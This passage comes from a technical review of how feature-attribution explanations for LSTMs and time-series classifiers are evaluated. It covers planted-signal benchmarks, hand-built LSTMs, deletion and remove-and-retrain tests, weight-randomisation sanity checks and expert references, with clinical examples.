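Some LSTMs learned to add the two numbers in the top row, here 0.9 and 0.6, and output 1.5. Others learned to subtract the later number from the earlier one, which gives 0.3. The correct attributions are 0.9 and 0.6 for addition and 0.9 and −0.6 for subtraction, with zero for every other step. Older versions of the task used separate markers to point out the two numbers. The redesigned task has no markers because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should receive.

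The networks are standard LSTMs with a single hidden unit, except that they output a number instead of a class. Arras and colleagues trained 50 of them per task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested the explanations on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The networks' average squared error was below 0.0001, so inaccurate networks could not account for wrong explanations. The table shows how closely the attributions for the first and second number correlated with the numbers, and what share of all attribution fell on the two correct steps.

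| Method | Addition: correlations | Addition: share | Subtraction: correlations | Subtraction: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 100.0%, 100.0% | 99.95% | 98.5%, −99.3% | 99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 99.96%, 99.95% | 99.7% | 97.9%, −98.8% | 98.3% |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0%, 100.0% | 99.9% | −25.9%, −50.0% | 49.4% |
| Occlusion | 99.99%, 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.0%, −69.0% | 25.4% |
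| LRP, equal split | 29.0%, 51.5% | 54.1% | 7.7%, −28.9% | 42.3% |
| LRP, absolute values | 7.0%, 12.4% | 18.0% | 1.2%, −23.0% | 15.1% |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8%, 10.1% | 18.1% | 3.1%, −8.4% | 15.0% |

Four methods were almost perfect on addition, but only two of them still worked on subtraction. The proportional and absolute-value rules put about 15% of the attribution on the correct steps when the networks subtracted, which is what an even spread over 13 or 14 steps would give.

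Subtraction is harder to explain because the order matters. To add, an LSTM only has to accumulate the top row, whatever order the numbers come in. To subtract, it has to use its gates to record that one number has already arrived and treat the next one differently. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition failed because the gates were close to fully open or closed, where its splitting of the squashing functions becomes inaccurate. The failure was also uneven across the 50 networks, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points in the method's correlation for the first number.

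They explain occlusion's result by saying that the networks had always seen two relevant numbers in training, so removing one disrupted their processing. This does not explain why three quarters of the attribution fell on the distracting numbers. But the networks had never seen a step with zeros in both entries either, so removing a distracting number may also have disturbed the gates. Occlusion correctly measured how these networks respond to a step of zeros, but it did not explain how they process the sequences they were trained on.

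### Mixed documents and verb agreement

Poerner and colleagues designed two tests that use real text but need no human annotation of the explanations. For the first, they shuffled the sentences of newsgroup posts or Yelp reviews and joined ten at a time into a mixed document. If a network classifies the result as a post about electronics, the word with the highest attribution should come from an electronics post. The second test uses networks that read the beginning of an English sentence and predict whether the next verb will be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the highest attribution should be on the subject, "link", not on "editor".

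The table shows how often each method's top word was correct for an LSTM. The agreement column covers only correct predictions.

| Method | Mixed newsgroup posts | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Occlusion of one word | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.25 | 0.63 |
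| Random word | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Always the last word | not tested | 0.66 |

LIMSSE, a version of LIME that Poerner and colleagues developed for text, runs the network on random excerpts of one to six words, which keeps the words in order. It was the best method on mixed posts, but on verb agreement, where a dependency can be too long to fit in a six-word excerpt, it did about as well as always choosing the word before the verb.

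The results also depended on the type of network. The size of the gradient found a correct word in 79% of mixed posts for the convolutional network and 25% for the LSTM. Testing this method only on convolutional networks would have made it seem much better than it is for recurrent ones.

Explanations did worse when the network was wrong. If an LSTM predicts a plural verb, the word the explanation ranks highest should at least be a plural noun. LRP met this standard in 91% of correct predictions but only 52% of wrong ones. The attributions may be less accurate when the network errs, or the network may have relied on something other than a noun.

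The correct explanation is less certain here than in the arithmetic task. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb is plural. Poerner and colleagues therefore advise against taking the absolute scores literally, but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. Those comparisons are valid only if the doubtful cases affect all methods about equally. For example, if an LSTM used "few", a method that correctly reported this would score lower than one that wrongly chose "events".

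*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) offers some support for the assumption that these networks use the subject. LSTMs that were better at predicting the verb also distinguished subjects more clearly from other nouns. But the paper measured this with LRP, so the result is not independent evidence in a test of LRP.

### Signals planted in time series

For measurements over time, researchers usually plant a signal in random noise. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, generated 70 datasets this way, combining ten arrangements of the signal with seven kinds of noise. Each sequence is a grid of 50 variables by 50 time steps. In the cells that carry the signal, they added 1 to the noise for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. These cells could form a fixed block in the middle, a block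 that moved from case to case, or a short burst across most variables.

They tested ten attribution methods on four kinds of network: a standard LSTM, an LSTM with attention, a convolutional network and a transformer. They report results only for networks with an accuracy above 95%. They scored the attributions on precision, which is high if the attribution falls on cells with the signal, and recall, which is high if it covers all of those cells.

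Most methods found the right time steps but not the right variables. When one variable at a time step got a high attribution, almost all 50 variables at that step did. The choice of network affected the scores more than the choice of method. With the LSTM, hiding the input cells that a method ranked highest did not clearly lower accuracy more than hiding random ones.

The exact cause is an open question, according to Ismail and colleagues, but the LSTM's equations suggest part of it. The gradient for the inputs at step $t$ is

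$$\nabla_{x_t} S_c = \sum_{k} U_k^{\top}\, \delta_{k,t}$$

where $k$ runs over the three gates and the candidate content, and $\delta_{k,t}$ is the sensitivity of the class score to that part of the LSTM at step $t$. The weights $U_k$ are the same at every step. If the LSTM is sensitive to a step, the gradient therefore tends to be large for every variable whose weights are not close to zero, whether or not that variable carries the signal.

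Ismail and colleagues propose scoring steps and variables separately. They hide one step at a time and measure how much the whole attribution map changes. For the steps that matter, they do the same with each variable, then multiply the two scores. With the convolutional network, this raised the combined precision and recall score of the gradient method from 0.33 to 0.40 for a fixed block and from 0.23 to 0.34 for a moving one. The improvement is modest and takes many more runs of the attribution method.

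A more recent benchmark, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), tested whether methods work equally well for both classes. The researchers planted one shape (a level shift, pulse, wave or trend) in 150 steps of noise. The two classes differed only in the shape's height or its length (30 or 60 steps). The researchers explained two convolutional networks with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. In seven of eight datasets, the attributions matched the steps containing the shape better for the class with the higher or longer shape.

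This may reflect the scoring as much as the methods. When the classes differ in pulse length, a network recognises a short pulse partly because the signal has returned to noise where a long pulse would continue. The time steps after the short pulse lie outside the planted window, so attributions there count as errors even if the network used those steps. When Baer and colleagues scored the same attributions by deletion tests, the opposite class did better in six of eight datasets. The correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across datasets and classes.

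### Whether the network uses the planted signal

A planted signal is a ground-truth explanation of the network only if the network uses it, and high accuracy does not prove that it does. Baer, the first author of the previous study, later released software for generating datasets with planted signals. In *xaitimesynth*, Baer (2026) states the usual assumption that an accurate network probably relies on the planted signal if that signal is the only difference between the classes. Baer also warns that the data generation process can accidentally introduce other differences.

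Rescaling can cause this. For example, two classes might consist of noise with a standard deviation of 1 plus a level shift over 60 of 150 steps, with a height of 1 in one class and 2 in the other. If the researcher then rescales each series to a standard deviation of 1, as is common, the noise outside the shift has a standard deviation of about 0.90 in the first class and 0.71 in the second. A network could distinguish the classes using only the background, and an attribution method that correctly highlighted the background would fail the test.

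Experiments with images show that a network may not rely on the features its designers expect. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network trained on pictures with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. It classified every training picture correctly but used only the objects at the edge. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) re-examined an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. A network trained on these pictures was also accurate when it saw only the animal. The benchmark's creators were therefore wrong to claim that a correct explanation should mark only the background, which they had argued because the background alone was enough to classify the pictures. The 2021 paper instead reassigns the labels so that a network can reach high accuracy only by using a feature planted in the pictures.

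Label reassignment rules out other signals, but the network may still use only part of the planted signal. One of Baer and colleagues' networks distinguished short from long level shifts with 100% accuracy, yet all three methods scored at or below chance on the long shifts. Level shifts may be a special case, because the attributions seem to concentrate on the points where the level changes. If the network uses only those points, the attributions are correct and the planted window is too wide.

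*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) removes most of this uncertainty by setting the LSTM's weights by hand. One task is to decide whether a string contains an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it, or one of three similar pairs. In "aacb", only the two a's and the b matter. Hao built two LSTMs that solve the task perfectly. One counts letters and pairs in its cell state, and the other simulates a finite automaton.

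To compare the methods, Hao repeatedly deleted the letter with the highest attribution until no pair was left. A method is better if it requires fewer deletions. A shortened string is still a valid input for this task.

| Method | Counting LSTM: letters deleted | Automaton LSTM: letters deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
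| LRP, signal takes all | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random choice | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result for one LSTM and did no better than chance for the other. LRP and gradient times input, the two methods that had passed the subtraction test, also failed on the automaton LSTM, marking only the last letter. Good results on one kind of mechanism are therefore weak evidence about another, and a doctor does not know which kind a trained network has learned.

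One problem with hand-set weights is that they can be more extreme than any that training produces. Hao's gates, for example, are almost fully open. A third LSTM uses a counter to compare the number of a's and b's. If a string began with a stretch containing equal numbers of each, the counter was back at zero after it. LRP then gave that stretch a score of zero in 99.8% of the test strings when the gates were very close to 1, but in only 2.2% when they were at 0.993, although the LSTM's accuracy also fell to 96.1%. *AttributionLab* favours designing both the data and the network, but it also acknowledges that tests on designed networks alone might be biased.

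### One fixed answer for different networks

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object in principle to scoring explanations against the same fixed answer for every model, because an explanation should depend on the model being explained. Suppose one LSTM recognises a planted block by its beginning and another by its end. If the benchmark's only correct answer is the whole block, an explanation that marks just the beginning gets the same score for both LSTMs, even though it is correct only for the first.

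Even an answer taken from the model can be too coarse if it is used only to rank the inputs. Rawal and colleagues, who work with tabular data, show this with linear models that have two inputs. Several common scores check only whether an explanation ranks the inputs correctly, so they treat a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 the same as one with weights of 0.99 and 0.98. Yet the second input hardly matters in the first model and matters almost as much as the first input in the other. The arithmetic test avoids this problem because it also checks the size of the attributions.

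A follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), examines models that perform about equally well but work differently. Someone who wants to hide that a model uses a protected attribute, such as race, can replace it with one that makes identical predictions but causes the explanation method to give a false explanation. Comparing that explanation with an ideal answer may still give it a high score, which is a serious weakness for a bank's auditor.

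Hao's experiment raises a milder form of the same issue, because Hao expects the same attributions for both LSTMs although they work differently. As with Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to LRP, whether this is reasonable depends on whether an explanation should describe only how the input affects the output or also the internal steps.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, try to meet the objection by deriving the correct explanation from each trained model. They generate pictures of birds with separate parts, such as wings and a tail, and turn each bird's outline into a time series by measuring the distance from the centre to each point along it. To measure how much a classifier relies on the wings, they remove the wings from the picture, convert the new outline and record the change in the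 output. The framework follows the original bird benchmark, which also trained its classifier on birds with missing parts so that such inputs would be familiar.

The correct explanation then describes how the model behaves, even if the model is inaccurate. That matters here because the time-series classifier, which uses random convolutions and is not recurrent, reached an F1 score of only 0.63, where 1 is perfect. But this approach defines importance as the effect of removing one part at a time, so it has the same flaw as occlusion. If either of two parts is enough for the classifier to recognise a bird, removing just one changes nothing. The "correct" importance of both is therefore zero, and Shapley values would count as wrong for giving each part half the credit.

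### From toy tasks to real classifiers

The remaining objection is that success on a toy task may not carry over to real tasks. Arras and colleagues tested the same methods on an LSTM that classifies film reviews, using a deletion test in which 0 means no better than removing random words and 100 means as good as a variant of occlusion. LRP with the signal-takes-all rule scored 97, contextual decomposition 92 and gradient times input 66. Contextual decomposition, which had failed at subtraction, therefore did much better than gradient times input, which had passed. Gradient times input probably had an advantage in the arithmetic task, because the output is a linear function of the two numbers and the method is exact for linear functions. Contextual decomposition may have benefited from less extreme gates in the larger LSTM. The deletion test also favours methods that resemble occlusion, so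 it does not establish which method is more faithful.

Arras and colleagues reply that their task is "necessary (though not sufficient)" for trusting a method in more complex settings. They deliberately chose an easy task, with a linear solution and one hidden unit. Passing it is therefore only weak evidence that a method works elsewhere, as the results on Hao's automaton LSTM confirm for both methods that passed. Failing it disproves the claim that a method works for LSTMs in general, but given contextual decomposition's result on film reviews, a method that fails may still work for a particular LSTM.

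Knowing why a method failed is therefore more useful than knowing its score. If contextual decomposition fails when gates are nearly fully open or closed, a hospital can measure how often the gates in its own LSTM are in that state. If occlusion fails because the network was never trained on missing numbers, the hospital can check whether its training data contain gaps like the ones occlusion creates. Such checks are unlikely to help with the three LRP rules that failed even at addition, since the signal-takes-all rule did better and takes no more computation.

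## The view that explanations should be tested by altering the input or the model

An attribution is a claim about one particular network. If an explanation attributes a patient's high predicted risk mainly to falling blood pressure, removing the fall from the record should lower the predicted risk. Anyone who can run the network can check this, without an expert or labelled reasons. Supporters of this view therefore want to judge whether an explanation is faithful by how the network's output changes. They can test the classifier that a hospital uses instead of one trained on an artificial task.

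### Deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deletion tests, which remove the highest-ranked inputs and measure the change in the prediction, are still a standard way to evaluate explanations. For example, *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compare its new classifier's explanations with SHAP's.

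*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text classifiers, introduced two scores for an explanation that selects a set of inputs $r$. With $p(x)$ for the probability of the predicted class, they are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Here $x \setminus r$ is the input without the selected parts, and $p(r)$ is the probability when only those parts remain. According to *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value means that the selected parts are sufficient.

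Suppose an explanation of the intensive-care patient's predicted risk of 0.86 selects heart rate and blood pressure. If removing both lowers the predicted risk to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.86 − 0.30 = 0.56. If keeping only those two gives a predicted risk of 0.80, sufficiency is 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree. In an example from Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, either of two signs can trigger an alarm. Marking only one sign gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 but the worst comprehensiveness, also 0. If the alarm requires both signs, marking one gives a perfect comprehensiveness of 1 but the worst sufficiency, also 1. Marking both signs gives the best value on both scores for either alarm. Marking the entire history does too, so a fair comparison has to fix how many inputs each explanation may mark.

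Another common score is the share of the input that must be removed before the predicted class changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which the explanations that did best on this score could have the worst sufficiency.

### Deleting words from film reviews

In 2019, Arras and colleagues ran a deletion test on film reviews using a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each sentence forwards and backwards. They deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences of at least ten words. In sentences the LSTM had classified correctly, they deleted the words with the highest attributions for the correct class, which should lower accuracy. In misclassified sentences, they deleted the words with the lowest attributions, which should remove evidence against the correct class and raise accuracy.

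As before, 0 stands for random deletions and 100 for occlusion, measured on the class probability.

| Method | Highest first, correct sentences | Lowest first, misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, class probability | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, class score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
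| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute values | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |

The squared gradient did worse than chance on misclassified sentences because it ranks unimportant words, such as "the", lowest, rather than words that count against the correct class.

The two versions of occlusion differ only in which output they measure, yet one corrected twice as many errors as the other. A word can cause an error by raising the score of a wrong class, and the score of the correct class does not show this. LRP and contextual decomposition also explain the score of a single class, so about 50 is probably the best result they could have achieved.

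### Training again after each deletion

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) notes that deletion, like occlusion, may change the output only because the altered input is unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed remove-and-retrain as a solution:

1. Rank the inputs of every training and test case by their attributions.
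2. Replace the top share, say 10%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network on the altered data and measure its accuracy on the altered test cases.
4. Repeat with larger shares.

If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly. The benchmark trains five networks for each method at each share, so comparing six methods at five shares takes 150 networks.

The new networks are trained on inputs with deletions, but they are no longer the network that the attributions explain. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the test therefore indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose heart rate and blood pressure each reveal shock, and the original network uses only blood pressure. A faithful explanation ranks blood pressure first. When blood pressure is deleted, the new network learns to use heart rate and is just as accurate, so the faithful explanation scores poorly.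 The benchmark paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant inputs are deleted.

The gaps can also reveal the class. If deletions based on the explanations mostly remove the last hours for patients who died and the first hours for survivors, a new network can distinguish the two groups by the position of the gaps. Similarly, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel's LSTMs predicted diagnoses from which tests staff had ordered.

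The test also favours smooth attributions. In an experiment with small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* found that two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than its own, and that smoothing its own maps removed the difference. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. In patient data, this bias could favour a method that marks a whole afternoon over one that marks only the single reading the network used.

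Remove-and-retrain is therefore suited to finding which measurements carry information about an illness, but auditing what a particular network does requires a test that leaves that network unchanged.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, altered the model instead of the input. They reasoned that everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing the weights with random numbers should substantially change an explanation. They randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new attribution map with the original.

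They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training cases and is no more accurate than guessing on new ones. If its explanations look like those of a properly trained network, the explanations cannot describe a relationship between inputs and classes.

The plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without any training.

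With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the object remained visible. Both methods multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so the input's pattern can remain visible in the attributions regardless of what the network has learned. The same should happen with patient data. With average values as the baseline, a very abnormal reading can get a large attribution even from an untrained network. A doctor who looked only at the size of the attributions might find such an explanation plausible.

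Failing the test is strong evidence against a method, but passing it proves little. A method that returned random numbers would pass, because its map would change every time. The outcome also depends on the set-up. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation also passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on how researchers randomise the weights.

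### Six methods on hospital records

The most relevant recent deletion test for clinical sequences is by Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They used diagnosis codes and laboratory results from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, to predict death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task they trained three networks: StageNet, which is recurrent; StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet; and a transformer.

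They tested integrated gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and three other methods. DeepLIFT passes the difference between the actual input and a reference input back through the network layer by layer. GIM adjusts the gradient to account for how attention layers compensate for changes. Chefer's method combines attention weights with their gradients, so it works only on the two networks with attention. A random ranking served as the control.

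Fan and colleagues scored about 1,000 random cases per task by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). The explanation in the example above, with a comprehensiveness of 0.56 and a sufficiency of 0.06, would score 0.53. The table shows the number of combinations of network and task in which each method scored higher.

| Method | Beat the random control | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
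| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Chefer | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

LIME and DeepLIFT each lost to a random ranking in three of the nine combinations. If the combinations were independent, a method no better than random would win at least six of nine about a quarter of the time, but all nine only once in 512 attempts. The combinations are not fully independent, since the networks share the same three tasks, but the difference between six wins and nine still matters. The counts don't show how large each win was.

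DeepLIFT lost to the control only on networks with attention. It beat the control on all three tasks with StageNet, the purely recurrent network. GIM came first only once, on a network without attention, where it is practically the same as gradient times input. A hospital with an ordinary recurrent classifier therefore has less reason to rule out DeepLIFT than the overall table suggests.

Fan and colleagues recommend adding attention layers to recurrent networks, because Chefer's method was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients and StageAttn predicted about as well as StageNet. This recommendation helps a hospital that is about to train a network, but not one that wants to explain a network it already has.

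They also advise against KernelSHAP and LIME because of the computing time. Explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would take an estimated 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME. A single patient, however, would take about 8 seconds with KernelSHAP and 2 seconds with LIME, which is fast enough for a doctor at the bedside. The computing time rules these methods out mainly for global explanations that add up local ones over a whole population.

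### Unfamiliar inputs

If the model is not retrained, its prediction can collapse when an input is unfamiliar. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, saw a class probability drop from 1 to 0 after one or two small changes, regardless of how relevant the changed values were. A test that deletes only the highest-ranked inputs would count such a drop as a success for the explanation.

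A second run that deletes the lowest-ranked inputs first exposes the problem. The degradation score compares the two runs:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(L_i - M_i\big)$$

$M_i$ is the class probability after deleting the $i$ highest-ranked inputs, and $L_i$ is the probability after deleting the $i$ lowest-ranked ones. Suppose the patient's risk falls to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30 as the highest-ranked inputs are deleted, and to 0.86, 0.84 and 0.80 as the lowest-ranked ones are deleted. The differences are 0.26, 0.44 and 0.50, and the score is their mean, 0.40. If every deletion reduced the risk to 0, whichever inputs were removed, the score would be 0.

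Like a random ranking, this control makes deletion tests usable for comparing methods, but it doesn't make the size of a single fall meaningful, because a comprehensiveness of 0.56 combines the importance of the deleted readings with the network's reaction to their absence. The control also fails if the network reacts more strongly to gaps at some positions than at others. If an LSTM responds mainly to its last few inputs, a gap at the end may disturb it more than one at the beginning, which would favour methods that rank late readings highly.

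### Methods that resemble the test

Occlusion is almost a deletion test itself, which is why Arras and colleagues used it to set the top of their scale. Šimić and colleagues ranked it alongside the other methods, and it came first overall, with an average rank of 1.1 among ten methods on LSTMs. This is weak evidence that occlusion is the most faithful method, since it did badly at explaining subtraction in the test with a known answer.

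The objection is weaker when a method with this advantage loses. LIME and KernelSHAP also work by removing inputs, but integrated gradients, which does not, beat LIME in all nine of Fan and colleagues' combinations and KernelSHAP in seven. Šimić and colleagues found the same order on LSTMs, with average ranks of 1.9 for integrated gradients, 5.7 for KernelSHAP and 6.2 for LIME. Integrated gradients may also have a smaller advantage if the test replaces inputs with values close to the method's baseline.

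Both results may also reflect how few altered inputs the researchers allowed. Fan and colleagues limited LIME to 200 per explanation, and Šimić and colleagues kept their software's default settings, although some of their series have 500 steps. By contrast, *Signal or noise?* (2026), a comparison of 12 methods on electrocardiograms, adjusted such settings until further changes had no visible effect. LIME and KernelSHAP might do better with more altered inputs, but would then take even longer.

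### The replacement value

Šimić and colleagues tested how much the result depends on what replaces a deleted value. They used 23 replacements, including zeros, the series average, several kinds of noise, smoothed versions of the signal and copies of neighbouring stretches. They tested these with 12 attribution methods, five datasets and five types of network, including an LSTM, with five trained networks of each type per dataset.

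They scored each combination on two properties. One is a version of the degradation score that gives most weight to the first deletions. With 20 deletions, the first counts fully and the tenth counts about 17%. The other, consistency, is the share of cases with a positive score minus the share with a negative one. The final index is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{CMI} = \frac{2}{|\text{DDS}|^{-1} + |\text{PES}|^{-1}}$$

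DDS is the weighted degradation score, and PES measures consistency. If their signs differ, the index is 0. A method with a DDS of 0.3 and a PES of 0.9 gets an index of 0.45. Because the index uses absolute values, a method that consistently ranks the inputs in reverse can score as well as one that ranks them correctly, so interpreting the index also requires checking the signs.

The choice of replacement made a large difference to the scores. For a convolutional network that detected engine faults, the best attribution method scored 0.45 with one replacement and 0.00 with another. No replacement was best in every case. The best one differed even between two convolutional networks with similar accuracy on the same heartbeat data, so the right choice depends on what a network has learned as well as on the data. On the heartbeat data, the LSTM was less sensitive to the replacement than the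 other networks. Its best score ranged from 0.26 to 0.77 across replacements, while the lowest value for each of the other four networks was about 0.01.

To remedy this, they use several replacements and average the resulting ranks, weighting each replacement by the square of the highest index that any attribution method achieved with it. This largely ignores replacements that distinguish poorly between the methods, but it also gives the most weight to those that favor the winning method, which was usually occlusion.

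*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* (2024) also uses several replacements, but measures their effect on a committee of separately trained classifiers. This makes the result depend less on the quirks of one network. For an auditor, it has the same drawback as remove-and-retrain, because the committee may use different parts of the signal than the audited network does.

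Despite these differences, the random ranking came last for LSTMs on every dataset and with both window lengths that Šimić and colleagues tried. The test can therefore distinguish informative methods from uninformative ones. A narrow lead with a single replacement value is much weaker evidence.

### Differences between classes

An average over all cases can hide a test that works for only one class. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* examined this with two convolutional networks on four datasets, and proposed subtracting a penalty from the average degradation score. For two classes, the adjusted score is

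$$\text{DS}_c = \overline{\text{DS}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\overline{\text{DS}}_1 - \overline{\text{DS}}_0\right|$$

If both classes have the same number of cases, the adjusted score equals the score of the worse class. On one dataset of engine recordings, occlusion had an average score of 0.205 and an adjusted score of −0.001 when zeros replaced the deleted values. The test sample was balanced, so the score must have been about 0.41 for one class and about 0 for the other. Integrated gradients had an average score of 0.173 and an adjusted score of 0.000.

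The researchers suspect that the networks associate particular replacement values with a class. A hospital's network, for example, could learn to associate average readings with survival. Replacing a dying patient's readings with averages would then lower the predicted risk of death, as it should in the test. But the same replacement would make survival look even more likely for a patient already expected to survive, so every explanation of a predicted survival would score low, even a correct one.

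Šimić and colleagues offer another reason. Their network for engine faults relied on fewer time steps to recognise a fault than to recognise a healthy engine, so deleting a few time steps was enough to change a fault prediction. Baer and colleagues make the more general point that deletion scores mix correctness with compactness. A perfectly faithful explanation gets a lower score if the network relies on many readings.

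This could also explain why Baer and colleagues found that, in artificial data, the class whose explanations scored better on deletion tests often scored worse against the known answers. A longer or stronger pattern is easier for an attribution method to locate, but the network may still recognise it after many of its steps are deleted.

The objection also affects the hospital study. Judging by the accuracies Fan and colleagues report, at most about one case in 200 had ketoacidosis. A random sample of 1,000 would therefore contain at most about five such patients, so the result for that task covers almost only explanations of why patients did not have the condition, and doctors would rarely ask for those.

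Comparing methods within one class avoids most of these problems because the replacement value and the network's behaviour are then the same for every explanation. For a rare condition, researchers would need to deliberately sample enough positive cases and report their scores separately.

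## The view that domain experts should be the reference

The main argument for using domain experts as the reference is that they have knowledge a computed score lacks unless someone builds it in. A cardiologist knows which parts of a heartbeat can indicate an infarction, and a fraud analyst knows what criminals do once they control an account. If a deletion test confirms that a network predicts death largely from how often the staff ordered creatinine tests, the hospital still needs a doctor to recognise that the number of tests reflects what the staff already suspected.

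Experts also decide whether to act on a prediction. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) draws on the interviews in *What Clinicians Want*, where clinicians asked for models that reason much as evidence-based medicine does and often kept using a model only if it agreed with their own judgement. Similarly, *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation* (Becerra Martinez, Cisek and colleagues, 2022) applies SHAP to its non-recurrent classifiers because clinicians want a list of the most influential features so that they can compare the model's decision with their own.

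This supports showing explanations to experts, but not treating their approval as proof that the explanations are faithful. Bakumenko and colleagues suggest checking whether a sepsis model relies on features unrelated to the illness. They also recommend checking the explanations themselves with deletion tests and randomised weights.

### Recognising an artefact

Expert knowledge is most useful when it exposes a network that relies on something irrelevant. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) describes an electrocardiogram classifier that, for some classes, had learned to use the average level of the signal. Cardiologists look at features such as the height of the QRS complex, the tall spike in each heartbeat. The researchers discovered the problem only after converting LRP attributions from time steps to frequencies, where the average has its own entry at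 frequency zero. Before the conversion, the attributions for a normal heartbeat made the classifier appear to concentrate on the QRS complex, as a cardiologist would.

If a network's score is the average of all readings, gradient times input gives each reading an attribution proportional to its value. A reading of 1.0 at the top of an ECG spike then gets ten times the attribution of a reading of 0.1 elsewhere. A cardiologist would probably approve the resulting map because it looks as if the network relies on the spike, although the network weights all readings equally. Experts can catch an artefact only if they can recognise it in the explanation.

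*GRAIL* (2026) gives its explanations in the expert's own units. A doctor can do little with the information that sample 137 was important, so the method divides a heartbeat into the P wave, the QRS complex, the T wave and the flat background, and calculates a Shapley value for each. These units make an explanation easier to judge, but they also limit what it can show. If a network used the average level of the signal, the method would divide the credit among the four regions, and none of the four values would reveal that the average was the cause.

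### Marking the evidence in advance

Researchers have obtained expert judgements in several ways, and each leaves something out.

| Procedure | Usual measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Experts mark the relevant parts before seeing an explanation | Overlap, precision and recall | Why a part matters |
| Experts rate an explanation | Average rating | Whether a false explanation would do as well |
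| Experts accept or reject statements taken from an explanation | Share of experts who agree | Whether the statement is true of the model |
| A clinical score replaces the expert | AUC, precision-recall area | Any evidence the score does not cover |

If experts mark the evidence first, the explanation cannot influence them. With $E$ for the cells an expert marks and $A$ for the cells an explanation ranks highest, the usual measures are

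$$P = \frac{|A \cap E|}{|A|}, \qquad R = \frac{|A \cap E|}{|E|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap E|}{|A \cup E|}$$

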